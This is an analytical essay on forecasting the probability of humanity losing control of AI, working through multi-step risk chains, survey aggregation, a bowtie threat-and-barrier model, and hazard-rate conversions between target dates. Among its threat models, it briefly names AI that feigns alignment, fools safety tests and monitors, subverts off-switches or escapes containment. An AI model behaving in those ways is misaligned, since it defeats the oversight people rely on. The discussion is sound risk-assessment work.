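When the superforecasters gave an overall probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. When combining several people's estimates, it is therefore better to multiply each person's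 answers first and then take the median.

In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrives by then, out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% is higher than the 1% partly because it assumes AGI arrives by 2070 and covers an extra 130 years.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions this distant. Twelve earlier reviewers of his report had disagreed even more, giving overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Splitting the question into premises had shown where they disagreed but hadn't brought their estimates much closer together.

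### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Some critics think the format pushes estimates down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and it starts with people failing to condition on the earlier steps. To estimate the probability of a late step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier step has happened and work out what else would be true there.

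A hidden common factor shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are very hard to control. If they are, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

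A forecaster who properly conditions each step on the earlier ones gives 50% to the first step, 82% to the second and 89% to the third, because each step that happens is evidence that the systems are hard to control.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can't get more than 11% for a chain of ten steps, whatever the subject. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. Without the market price, the 90% might have sounded overconfident.

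Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report thought the argument should start from what survival requires rather than what disaster requires. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, accepted that the risk was at least 5% but thought this figure was much too low. He argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, similarly wanted to ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it could avoid a particular catastrophe. If reaching such a state takes five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of getting there, and disaster looks likely. The same numbers make disaster look unlikely when they are assigned to the steps leading to it.

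Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replied that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events really need many conditions, which a single overall estimate can hide. As a check, he regrouped his argument into three premises, with values of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as the probability of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. These checks show that his numbers are consistent, but they are weak evidence against the bias because he was already used to the six premises. Kaufman, whose cryonics calculation Yudkowsky had used as a bad example, agrees that people can misuse the method but defends it.

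Comparing both kinds of answer from the same people gives a rough measure of the effect. For Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated a version of Carlsmith's steps and also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average direct estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if someone invents AGI, was 23.2%, while the product of their average answers to the steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The product was lower in both cases, as the critics would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The gap can be larger for individuals. Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave values for the steps that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

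A forecaster who projects the risk by steps should also estimate the overall probability directly. If the two estimates differ a lot, the forecaster has to decide which one to change.

### When the mean and the median part

Bates collected the survey to find out what happens when forecasters are very unsure about the probability of each step. He borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. He picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, then multiplied the answers together as if they came from a single forecaster. He repeated this 5,000 times to get a distribution of possible risks.

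The median simulated risk was slightly under 3%, and about 5% of the simulated risks were at least 50%. The geometric mean, Bates's headline result, was 1.6%. The arithmetic mean was far higher. Bates describes it as perhaps around 15%, and with independent draws it should be close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers.

The figures differ because a very low answer changes a product much more than a very high one. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while raising it to 100% increases the product only to 7.8%. A chain with several uncertain steps is likely to include at least one low answer, so most products are small and a few are very large.

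Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but the overall probability of catastrophe can still be 3% or higher. Someone who can't tell which possible world they live in faces the average risk across those worlds, so the arithmetic mean is the right figure for a cumulative probability, as it was for forecasters who are equally likely to be right. The distribution is still useful for deciding what to research. If the world is either nearly safe or very dangerous, finding out which could be very valuable, and Bates recommends spending more on that research.

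The random draws can also combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of containment, even if nobody holds both views. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to each of two steps, and an optimist gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the simulation mixes their answers, the average falls to 25%. Bates acknowledges this problem and warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers to different questions are correlated. He also treats disagreement among 42 self-selected people as if it described uncertainty about the world.

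### Dividing catastrophes by scenario

A 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest worked in the opposite order, first estimating the chance of any AI-related catastrophe and then asking what share of it would involve loss of control. It put the overall chance of a catastrophe at 26%, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This estimate was based on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, adjusted with a model that gave AGI a more than 65% chance of arriving by then.

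They then built a tree of 16 scenarios from four two-way branches: competition between developers or countries is intense or mild, AI capabilities take off fast or slowly, one system or several take the lead, and the leading systems are aligned or misaligned. For example, the scenario with intense competition, a fast takeoff, a single leading system and misalignment accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 12.6% of all catastrophes. For each scenario, they judged how often people would have lost control of the AI and how often humanity could recover.

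Added up across the scenarios, the estimates imply that 22% of catastrophes would involve an unrecoverable loss of control, and another 13% a loss of control with some chance of recovery. If AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control is therefore 0.26 × 22% = 5.7%, or 9.1% if recoverable cases also count. With a 65% chance that AGI arrives by then, the unconditional figures are about 3.7% and 5.9%.

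This approach has an advantage over a single chain: the shares have to add up to 100%, so a forecaster can't raise the share for loss of control without lowering the share for something else, such as a pandemic that people engineer with an obedient AI. Existential catastrophes without loss of control received a slightly higher probability, 6.0%.

However, the tree only divides up the 26%, so doubling that figure would double all the results. The authors didn't know how the Metaculus forecasters had reached their answers, and they expected the uncertainty to be huge. When a commenter pointed out that they had ignored AI-enabled cyberattacks, they agreed. They also thought they should have spoken to some researchers instead of relying so heavily on the literature.

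### A bowtie model of threats and barriers

Safety engineers use bowtie diagrams to analyse accidents in places such as chemical plants. The accident, or top event, is in the middle. On the left are the threats that could cause it and the barriers that might stop each one. On the right are the consequences and the barriers that might limit them. A preprint posted in June 2026 applies this method to loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Unlike the surveys of catastrophe, it estimates the probability of the loss of control itself.

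On the left side, each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. For threat i, with starting probability bᵢ and barriers that fail with probabilities fᵢ₁, fᵢ₂ and so on, the model calculates

pᵢ = bᵢ × fᵢ₁ × fᵢ₂ × …

It then adds the six results to get the probability of losing control. The table shows the calculation with the preprint's central values.

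| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (AI rapidly improves itself) | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Safety testing 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (AI only pretends to share its developers' goals) | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
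| Loss of corrigibility (AI no longer accepts correction) | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | Hardware failsafes 65%, backup switches 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% |

The modellers gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value. They then drew a random value for each input from its range and repeated this 1,000 times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The median chance of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above 12.4% because several of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

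Adding the six threats assumes they don't overlap. But an AI system that seeks power has reasons to deceive its developers and disable its off-switch, so three of the rows could describe a single event. If so, keeping only the largest of the three lowers the total to 8.3%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate routes can inflate a probability, just as listing many steps can deflate it. It's also questionable whether the misuse row counts as losing control, because the preprint describes it as people turning an aligned AI into a weapon. Removing only that row gives a total of 10.0%.

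The evidence for the inputs is thin. The 60% failure rate for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. For many other barriers, the modellers note that they inferred a figure because their source gives none. They also took inputs from expert estimates in Carlsmith's report and AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so the model's agreement with expert estimates, which they cite in its favour, is not independent confirmation.

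### Why the interval is too narrow

The preprint's narrow intervals, such as 11.3% to 14.4%, mostly result from drawing every input independently. In most runs, some inputs come out high and others low, and the differences cancel out. The preprint calls the narrow intervals a sign of robustness, but they don't show that the risk is known to within a couple of percentage points.

In the published ranges, each of the six results has a standard deviation of about 20% of its average. The standard deviation of their total is about 9% if the six vary independently, and about 21% if they all rise and fall together. If independence is assumed, adding more rows to the table would narrow the interval further, even with no new knowledge about AI. Running the simulation more times would estimate the same interval more precisely but wouldn't make it more realistic.

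The assumption that these inputs are independent is hard to defend. Whether AI systems can easily deceive people affects deception, shutdown and monitoring. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power are each listed as barriers in three rows, but the simulation draws a separate value each time. In a single run, the same alignment techniques can therefore be fairly reliable against self-improvement and unreliable against deception.

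The preprint's own sensitivity test gives results well outside the interval. With all six starting probabilities at their low values and the barriers unchanged, the chance of losing control is 8.2%. With the high values, it is 17.9%. Moving the barriers to their low or high values as well widens the range to 4.3–30.1%. These extremes aren't especially likely, but a single misjudgment of how dangerous AI is would shift many inputs in the same direction. All of these results use the same six threats and the same formula, so they don't include uncertainty about the model itself.

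### Barriers that fail together

A more serious form of dependence concerns the failures themselves. Suppose a threat has a 15% chance of arising and three barriers stand in its way, each with a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the threat gets through with a probability of

0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.9%.

If a single cause makes all three barriers fail together, the second and third add no protection, and the probability is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Even a one-in-five chance that the barriers fail or hold as a group raises the probability to 3.0%, if they are otherwise independent.

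The same change roughly triples the bowtie model's estimate. If the barriers in each row depend on each other as strongly as possible, they all fail together as often as the most reliable one fails. For recursive self-improvement, this gives 0.15 × 0.4 = 6%, instead of 1.6%. The total across all six rows rises to 37.7%, even though the starting probabilities and the reliability of each barrier stay the same. The preprint mentions that correlated failures could make its estimate too low, but its simulation doesn't include them.

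On these inputs, the true probability is probably between 12.4% and 37.7%. There is particular reason to expect AI safeguards to fail together, because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith points out, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI system that can fool its safety tests may use the same ability to fool the people monitoring it. Competition between developers is another shared cause of failure, since a company in a hurry might cut back on testing, monitoring and access controls at once.

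A modeler can handle this by identifying a cause that could disable several barriers together, giving it its own probability, and estimating the barriers' failure rates separately with and without it. This is the same correction as for the three steps with a hidden common factor, and it usually makes a larger difference than refining the failure rate of any single barrier.

### The severity score

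The right side of the bowtie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each rated 7 to 10 on a ten-point severity scale. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 "conditional on the top event" and concludes that emergency measures would limit the damage in most cases even after people lose control.

The score of 1.85 covers all cases, including the 87% in which nobody loses control and the severity is zero. According to the methods section, the model multiplies the probability of losing control by the failure probabilities of the emergency barriers, and then by the severity. The score is low mostly because losing control is unlikely in the model, not because the emergency barriers work well.

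Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives a severity of about 14 if people lose control. This exceeds the ten-point scale because the model adds the scores of consequences that can happen together. With the central values, a loss of control leads to an average of 1.6 of the six consequences, and those that occur have an average severity of 8.7. On the preprint's inputs, then, losing control usually has grave results. Consequences in the category that includes disempowerment and extinction follow in about 23% of cases, which gives them a probability of 2.9% by 2070.

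### One probability for the whole period

None of these models represents change over time. Carlsmith's premises and the bowtie cover the whole period to 2070, the scenario model assumes only that AGI arrives by then, and Bates's calculation has no end date. The bowtie gives alignment techniques the same 45% failure rate in 2027 and in 2069, although safeguards and the systems they have to restrain will both change.

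Producing a figure for 2050 requires changing more than one input. In Carlsmith's chain, for example, replacing the 65% with the chance that people can build APS systems by 2050 means the later premises need lower values too. A system that first becomes possible in 2049 has almost no time to spread, do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity before the target date. How much lower the values should be depends on how quickly each step follows the last.

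The bowtie's 12.8% is not tied to any date. The probability by 2050 could be anywhere from zero, if all the danger comes after 2050, to 12.8%, if it all comes before.

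## Carrying an estimate from one date to another

Converting the bowtie model's 12.8% by 2070, or a survey answer about 2100, into a figure for 2050 requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time. The simplest is that it stays constant.

### Constant hazard

With the same hazard h every year, the formula for cumulative probability becomes P = 1 − exp(−hT). A probability P₁ for a date T₁ years away therefore implies, for a date T₂ years away,

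P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₁)^(T₂/T₁).

Counting from the middle of 2026, the end of 2050 is 24.5 years away and the end of 2100 is 74.5. A 10% probability by 2100 becomes 1 − 0.9^(24.5/74.5) = 3.4% by 2050, and the bowtie's 12.8% by 2070 becomes 7.3%.

The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming rapid progress, is also 10%. Their median for 2050 is 5%, higher than the 3.4% that a constant hazard would give. Converting in the other direction, a constant hazard would turn 5% by 2050 into 14.4% by 2100, which is higher than their 10% median.

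*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to the tasks of AI agents and compares it to radioactive decay, where the chance of survival declines exponentially and the half-life fully describes the danger. A 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 corresponds to a half-life of about 490 years. Under this model, a world that reached 2100 without a catastrophe would face the same danger in 2101 as in 2026, however AI had changed in between.

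### The hazards behind the survey medians

With forecasts for several dates, one can calculate the average hazard between them instead of assuming it. If the probability is P₁ by one date and P₂ by a date n years later, the average hazard over those n years is

h = ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / n.

For the rapid-progress medians of 1%, 5% and 10%, this gives an annual risk of 0.22% to the end of 2030, 0.21% from then to 2050, and 0.11% from 2050 to 2100. The table adds the slow-progress medians and the medians from the 2022 tournament. The tournament's rates are counted from October 2022, when it ended.

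| Forecasters | Yearly hazard to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Tournament experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |

In every row except the rapid-progress one, the hazard is highest between 2030 and 2050. In the rapid-progress row, it does not rise after 2030, and it falls after 2050.

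Small differences between these hazards mean little because respondents prefer round numbers. If the rapid-progress median for 2030 were 0.5% instead of 1%, the annual hazard would be 0.11% until 2030 and would double after that. Rounding could even explain the larger decline after 2050. If the panel's actual estimates were 4% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, the hazard would rise slightly after 2050.

There is a more basic problem with treating medians for different dates as one person's forecast. Suppose three people give these probabilities:

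| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 6% |
| C | 8% | 30% |

The medians, 5% and 10%, imply that the hazard roughly halves after 2050, even though both A and C expect it to rise. This happens because the 5% comes from B and the 10% from A. Calculating each person's hazards before taking the median gives 0.21% a year before 2050 and 0.19% after, which is almost no change. Only someone with the individual answers, such as the organiser, can do this calculation.

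Forecasts for two dates also don't determine how the risk is spread over the years between them. For engineered pandemics, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that the yearly hazard jumps at some date after 2030. The later the jump, the higher the hazard must be afterwards to match the forecasts. The tournament experts' AI forecast is 5% by 2050. If the jump comes at the start of 2031, matching it requires a hazard of 0.24% a year until 2050, which gives a 2.7% probability by 2040. If the jump comes ten years later, the hazard has to be about 0.44% a year in the 2040s, and the probability by 2040 is only 0.8%.

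### Danger concentrated in a transition

The hazard might be high only while AI is overtaking human abilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model in which the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" is the danger of having systems of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month they exist. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. If progress stopped, only the state hazard would continue.

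A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of an estimate is state hazard and how much is step hazard. Extra years add state hazard even if AI doesn't progress, but they add step hazard only if capabilities advance.

In the baseline of a related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two kinds contribute equally to a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, the period of rapid AI progress. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months. The estimated probability of catastrophe would therefore be 29% for a target date just before those months and 75% for one three months later.

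Moving the date another fifty years later would not raise the estimate, because the model includes no risk after the takeoff is complete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The danger might end then, for example, because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control could help align its successors. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from these models.

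If all the danger comes from a transition like this, the probability of losing control by 2050 is the chance that the transition happens by then, multiplied by the chance of losing control during it. For example, a 60% chance of a transition by 2050 and a 15% risk during it give 9%. If the chance of a transition by 2100 is 90%, the probability by 2100 is 13.5%. Extending the same 9% to 2100 at a constant hazard would give 25%.

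The LEAP medians don't show such a sharp peak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, only a tenth of the 10% risk falls before the end of 2030 and half comes after 2050, whereas a forecaster who thought the danger would pass with the transition would expect most of it around 2030. The experts may expect the danger to outlast the transition, or the medians may combine forecasts of an early peak with forecasts of a late one.

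Forecasters can also disagree widely about the risk this century because they expect the transition at different dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, although both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

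If the hazard were constant, the concerned group's 40% for the next thousand years would mean only a 3.9% risk before 2100. Their estimate for that period is 20%, for a narrower set of outcomes, which implies that they expect a much higher hazard this century than later. We can therefore infer little about the risk by 2050 from the near-agreement about the next thousand years.

### Safeguards that catch up

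The hazard could also fall because people get better at controlling AI faster than AI gets harder to control. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the risk from each new advance will probably decline as researchers learn more about alignment. Using this idea requires an initial level of risk and a rate of decline. If the hazard starts at h₀ and falls by a fraction d each year, all the yearly hazards from now on add up to

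h₀ + h₀(1 − d) + h₀(1 − d)² + … = h₀/d.

If an annual hazard starts at 0.5% and falls by 5% a year, it adds up to 0.1 over all future years, so the probability that the event ever happens is only 9.5%. Most of this risk comes early. If the first year is 2027, the probability is 6.8% by the end of 2050 and 9.3% by the end of 2100. With a constant hazard of 0.5%, the probabilities would be 11.3% and 30.9%.

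In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) does a similar calculation for existential risk from all causes. At a steady 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks the risk could keep falling without ever greater effort, because institutions and knowledge built now would keep reducing it later, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

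If the yearly hazard is low enough, it doesn't have to keep falling for the total risk to stay small. *What is existential security* gives the example of a steady risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

### Not knowing which world we live in

An estimated hazard can fall even if nothing becomes safer. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI is very hard to control, with a hazard of 5% a year, and a 90% chance that there is no danger at all. The probability of losing control within T years is

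P(T) = 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.05T)).

This gives a risk of 7.0% after 24 years and 9.8% after 74 years. The risk can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that there was no danger to begin with. A constant hazard that also gave 7.0% after 24 years would give 20% after 74 years.

The forecaster's overall hazard starts at 0.5% a year. If the world gets through 24 years without losing control of AI, this is evidence that it was a safe one, so the probability of living in the dangerous world falls from 10% to 3.2% and the overall hazard falls to 0.16% a year. After 74 years, the overall hazard is 0.014%. It falls only because the forecaster has become more confident of not living in the dangerous world. No safeguard has improved, and the hazard in that world is still 5% a year.

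Demographers have long known that mixing groups with different death rates can make the overall rate appear to fall, because the most vulnerable people die first. The same problem has come up in research on AI agents. Analyses published after the half-life model found that agents' failure rates seem to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data can't separate a hazard that falls during each task from differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can separate them. We can't rerun history, so if decades pass without a loss of control, we can't use that method to find out why.

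Years without a loss of control are evidence of safety only if the danger was already present. Suppose that in the dangerous world the 5% hazard begins in 2041, when sufficiently capable systems arrive. Reaching 2040 safely is then no evidence about which world we live in, and the probability of losing control is 3.9% by 2050 and 9.5% by 2100. These figures are close to the LEAP experts' 5% and 10%, although no safeguard improves in this example either. We therefore can't infer from the experts' numbers alone that they expect safeguards to catch up.

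### Whether the period of high risk is temporary

A longer debate about existential risk from all causes also asks whether the hazard eventually falls. Ord put the risk at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this one. He attributes the increase to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and expects the risk to rise further each century if this continues. Even a constant risk of one in six per century would leave humanity a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord concludes that the period of high risk is unlikely to last more than a few centuries.

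This argument doesn't show that humanity will become safe, because the period would also end if humanity destroyed itself. Ord thinks humanity is likely to get through it, since human action causes these risks and can therefore address them, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that judgement.

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, and his paper *High risk, low reward* challenges the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life in expectation. If it drops only to 1%, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries, because another catastrophe would probably end humanity much sooner. Someone who believes both that the risk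 is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must therefore also believe that the period of danger will be short and that the risk will then fall enormously.

Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to support such a drop. Even if humanity became more united, for instance, a world government would represent at most about twenty times as many people as the governments of several large countries do, so it would have more reason to reduce global risks, but not thousands of times more. Voters might also reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

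Thorstad gives more weight to Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the largest risks come from new technology. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

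He also doesn't expect settling other planets to help much in the near future. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI system powerful enough to control everyone on Earth.

These are good reasons not to assume that existential risk will almost disappear, but they are much weaker objections to a falling hazard in a projection to 2100. The LEAP medians imply that the hazard roughly halves after 2050, while Thorstad argues against a fall of several hundredfold or more. He also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the period of danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This is the most important case for loss of control. An obedient AI might help people control its successors,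 or the risk might end because AI systems had already taken over and people had no control left to lose.

Ord's argument is of little help in projecting the risk to 2050. Even if a period of high risk lasts only a century, it would cover all the years until then, and the hazard within it could be constant, rising or concentrated in a few years. The argument matters more for target dates several centuries away.

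### A society that stays vulnerable

Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control will happen eventually unless society avoids or carefully manages what they call a state of vulnerability. In this state, an AI system has the capabilities, access and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further human help. They think society will probably reach this state, because AI systems keep improving and competition rewards people for giving them more access. A capable system might also get around its restrictions and gain access itself.

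From then on, a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control. The malfunction could be misalignment or a failure unrelated to the system's goals, such as when some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" to users who had asked about an unrelated, very rare string. Stix and colleagues argue that even a complete solution to alignment would not rule out such failures, which people usually discover only when they happen. They therefore see every new system, or change in a system's permissions, as another opportunity for one to occur.

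Stix and colleagues' conclusion holds if the chance of failure stays above some fixed level. With a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 deployments and 63% after 1,000. But failure isn't certain just because the chance is never zero. If the chance started at one in a thousand and fell by 1% with each deployment, the probability of at least one failure would never exceed 9.5%. Asking for a guarantee that the probability of a malfunction is zero, as they do, is therefore stricter than necessary.

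Keeping the total small would still be difficult. If the chance of failure per deployment halved every ten years and the yearly number of deployments doubled over the same period, the hazard would stay constant and loss of control would eventually become almost certain. Stix and colleagues accept that strong testing, monitoring and emergency plans might hold off a loss of control indefinitely. They call this suspension, and warn that people may not know whether it is working or why.

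The argument doesn't include any probabilities, and "eventually" could be a very long time. A permanent hazard of 0.01% a year makes loss of control practically certain eventually, but gives only a 0.24% chance in the first 24 years. At 5% a year, the chance over the same period is about 70%. A forecaster who accepts the argument still has to estimate when society becomes vulnerable and how high the hazard will be after that.

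### From 2050 to 2100 and back

The table converts probabilities between target dates under different assumptions, counting from mid-2026. The middle column starts from 10% by 2100, and the last two start from 5% by 2050.

| How the hazard changes | 10% by 2100: by 2050 | 5% by 2050: by 2100 | 5% by 2050: by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.4% | 14.4% | 30.6% |
| Ends with a transition before 2050 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
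| Falls by 5% each year | 7.4% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Unknown: either zero or 5% a year | 7.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Zero until 2041, then constant | 1.7% | 26.5% | 56.0% |

The last row is one version of lasting vulnerability. If every row starts from a 10% probability by 2100, this one gives the lowest probability by 2050, because most of the dangerous years come later. It gives the highest probability by every later date if the rows instead start from 5% by 2050. Someone who expects society to become vulnerable late and stay that way can therefore, without contradiction, be less worried about 2050 than most forecasters and more worried about 2200.

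The rows for a falling hazard and for an unknown one are almost identical, but the two cases call for different responses. Cutting back on safeguards would raise the risk again if the hazard falls only because they keep improving, but would make no difference if there was never any danger. Someone in 2050 who knew only that the world had kept control so far would have trouble telling these cases apart.

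## Choosing an assumption about capability growth

The last row of the table reduces the forecast of AI capabilities to a single date by assuming that the danger begins in 2041. Nobody knows when AI systems might first become capable of escaping human control, so a projection needs a probability for each year in which that could happen.

### From arrival dates to a probability

Let a(y) be the chance that such capabilities arrive in year y, and r(y) the chance that people lose control between that arrival and the end of 2050. The projected probability is

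P = a(2027) × r(2027) + a(2028) × r(2028) + … + a(2050) × r(2050).

Later arrivals add nothing because they come after the target date.

An April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is one source for the arrival dates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' answers imply a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is only approximate because it multiplies medians.

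Suppose the danger begins with AGI, and there is a 10% chance of losing control once it arrives. The panel's dates imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the risk by then is 0.4 × 10% = 4%. A forecaster who accepts the same 10% but is 90% confident of AGI by 2050 gets 9%, and the difference comes entirely from when AGI is expected to arrive.

This calculation assigns the same risk by 2050 to AGI that arrives in 2029 and AGI that arrives in 2049. One correction is to spread the 10% risk evenly over the twenty years after arrival, at half a percentage point a year. AGI that arrives at the start of 2031 then brings the full 10% by the end of 2050, while AGI that arrives at the start of 2046 brings only 2.5%. The table applies this correction to the panel's dates and to those of a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2039 and a further 10% chance of arriving between then and 2050.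 It assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period.

| Arrival | Average risk by the end of 2050 | Panel: chance of arrival, contribution | Early view: chance of arrival, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 8.6% | 20%, 1.7% | 80%, 6.9% |
| 2040–2050 | 3.0% | 20%, 0.6% | 10%, 0.3% |
| Later or never | 0% | 60%, 0% | 10%, 0% |
| Total | | 2.3% | 7.2% |

The panel's figure falls by over 40% and the early forecaster's by only a fifth, so the early forecaster's risk is now three times the panel's instead of about twice. Most of the panel's risk now falls after 2050. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, the total eventual risk is 8%, and less than a third of that falls before the end of 2050.

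### AGI as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard for AGI. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system could be dangerous long before it meets this standard. It might be excellent at hacking and AI research but mediocre at family law, or too expensive to compete with human workers. A company could also lose control of a system it had never sold. If dangerous capabilities come ten years before AGI, the relevant figure is the panel's chance of AGI by 2060. Linear interpolation between the panel's 2050 and 2065 forecasts puts this at about 53%. At a flat 10% risk, the probability of losing control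 by 2050 rises from 4% to 5.3%.

The danger could also begin after AGI arrives, because AI could do most office work well and still be unable to keep itself running against determined opposition. A forecaster who uses a predicted date for AGI has to say how much earlier or later the danger would begin.

### The trend in task horizons

Many forecasts of arrival dates rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the task horizon used since. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

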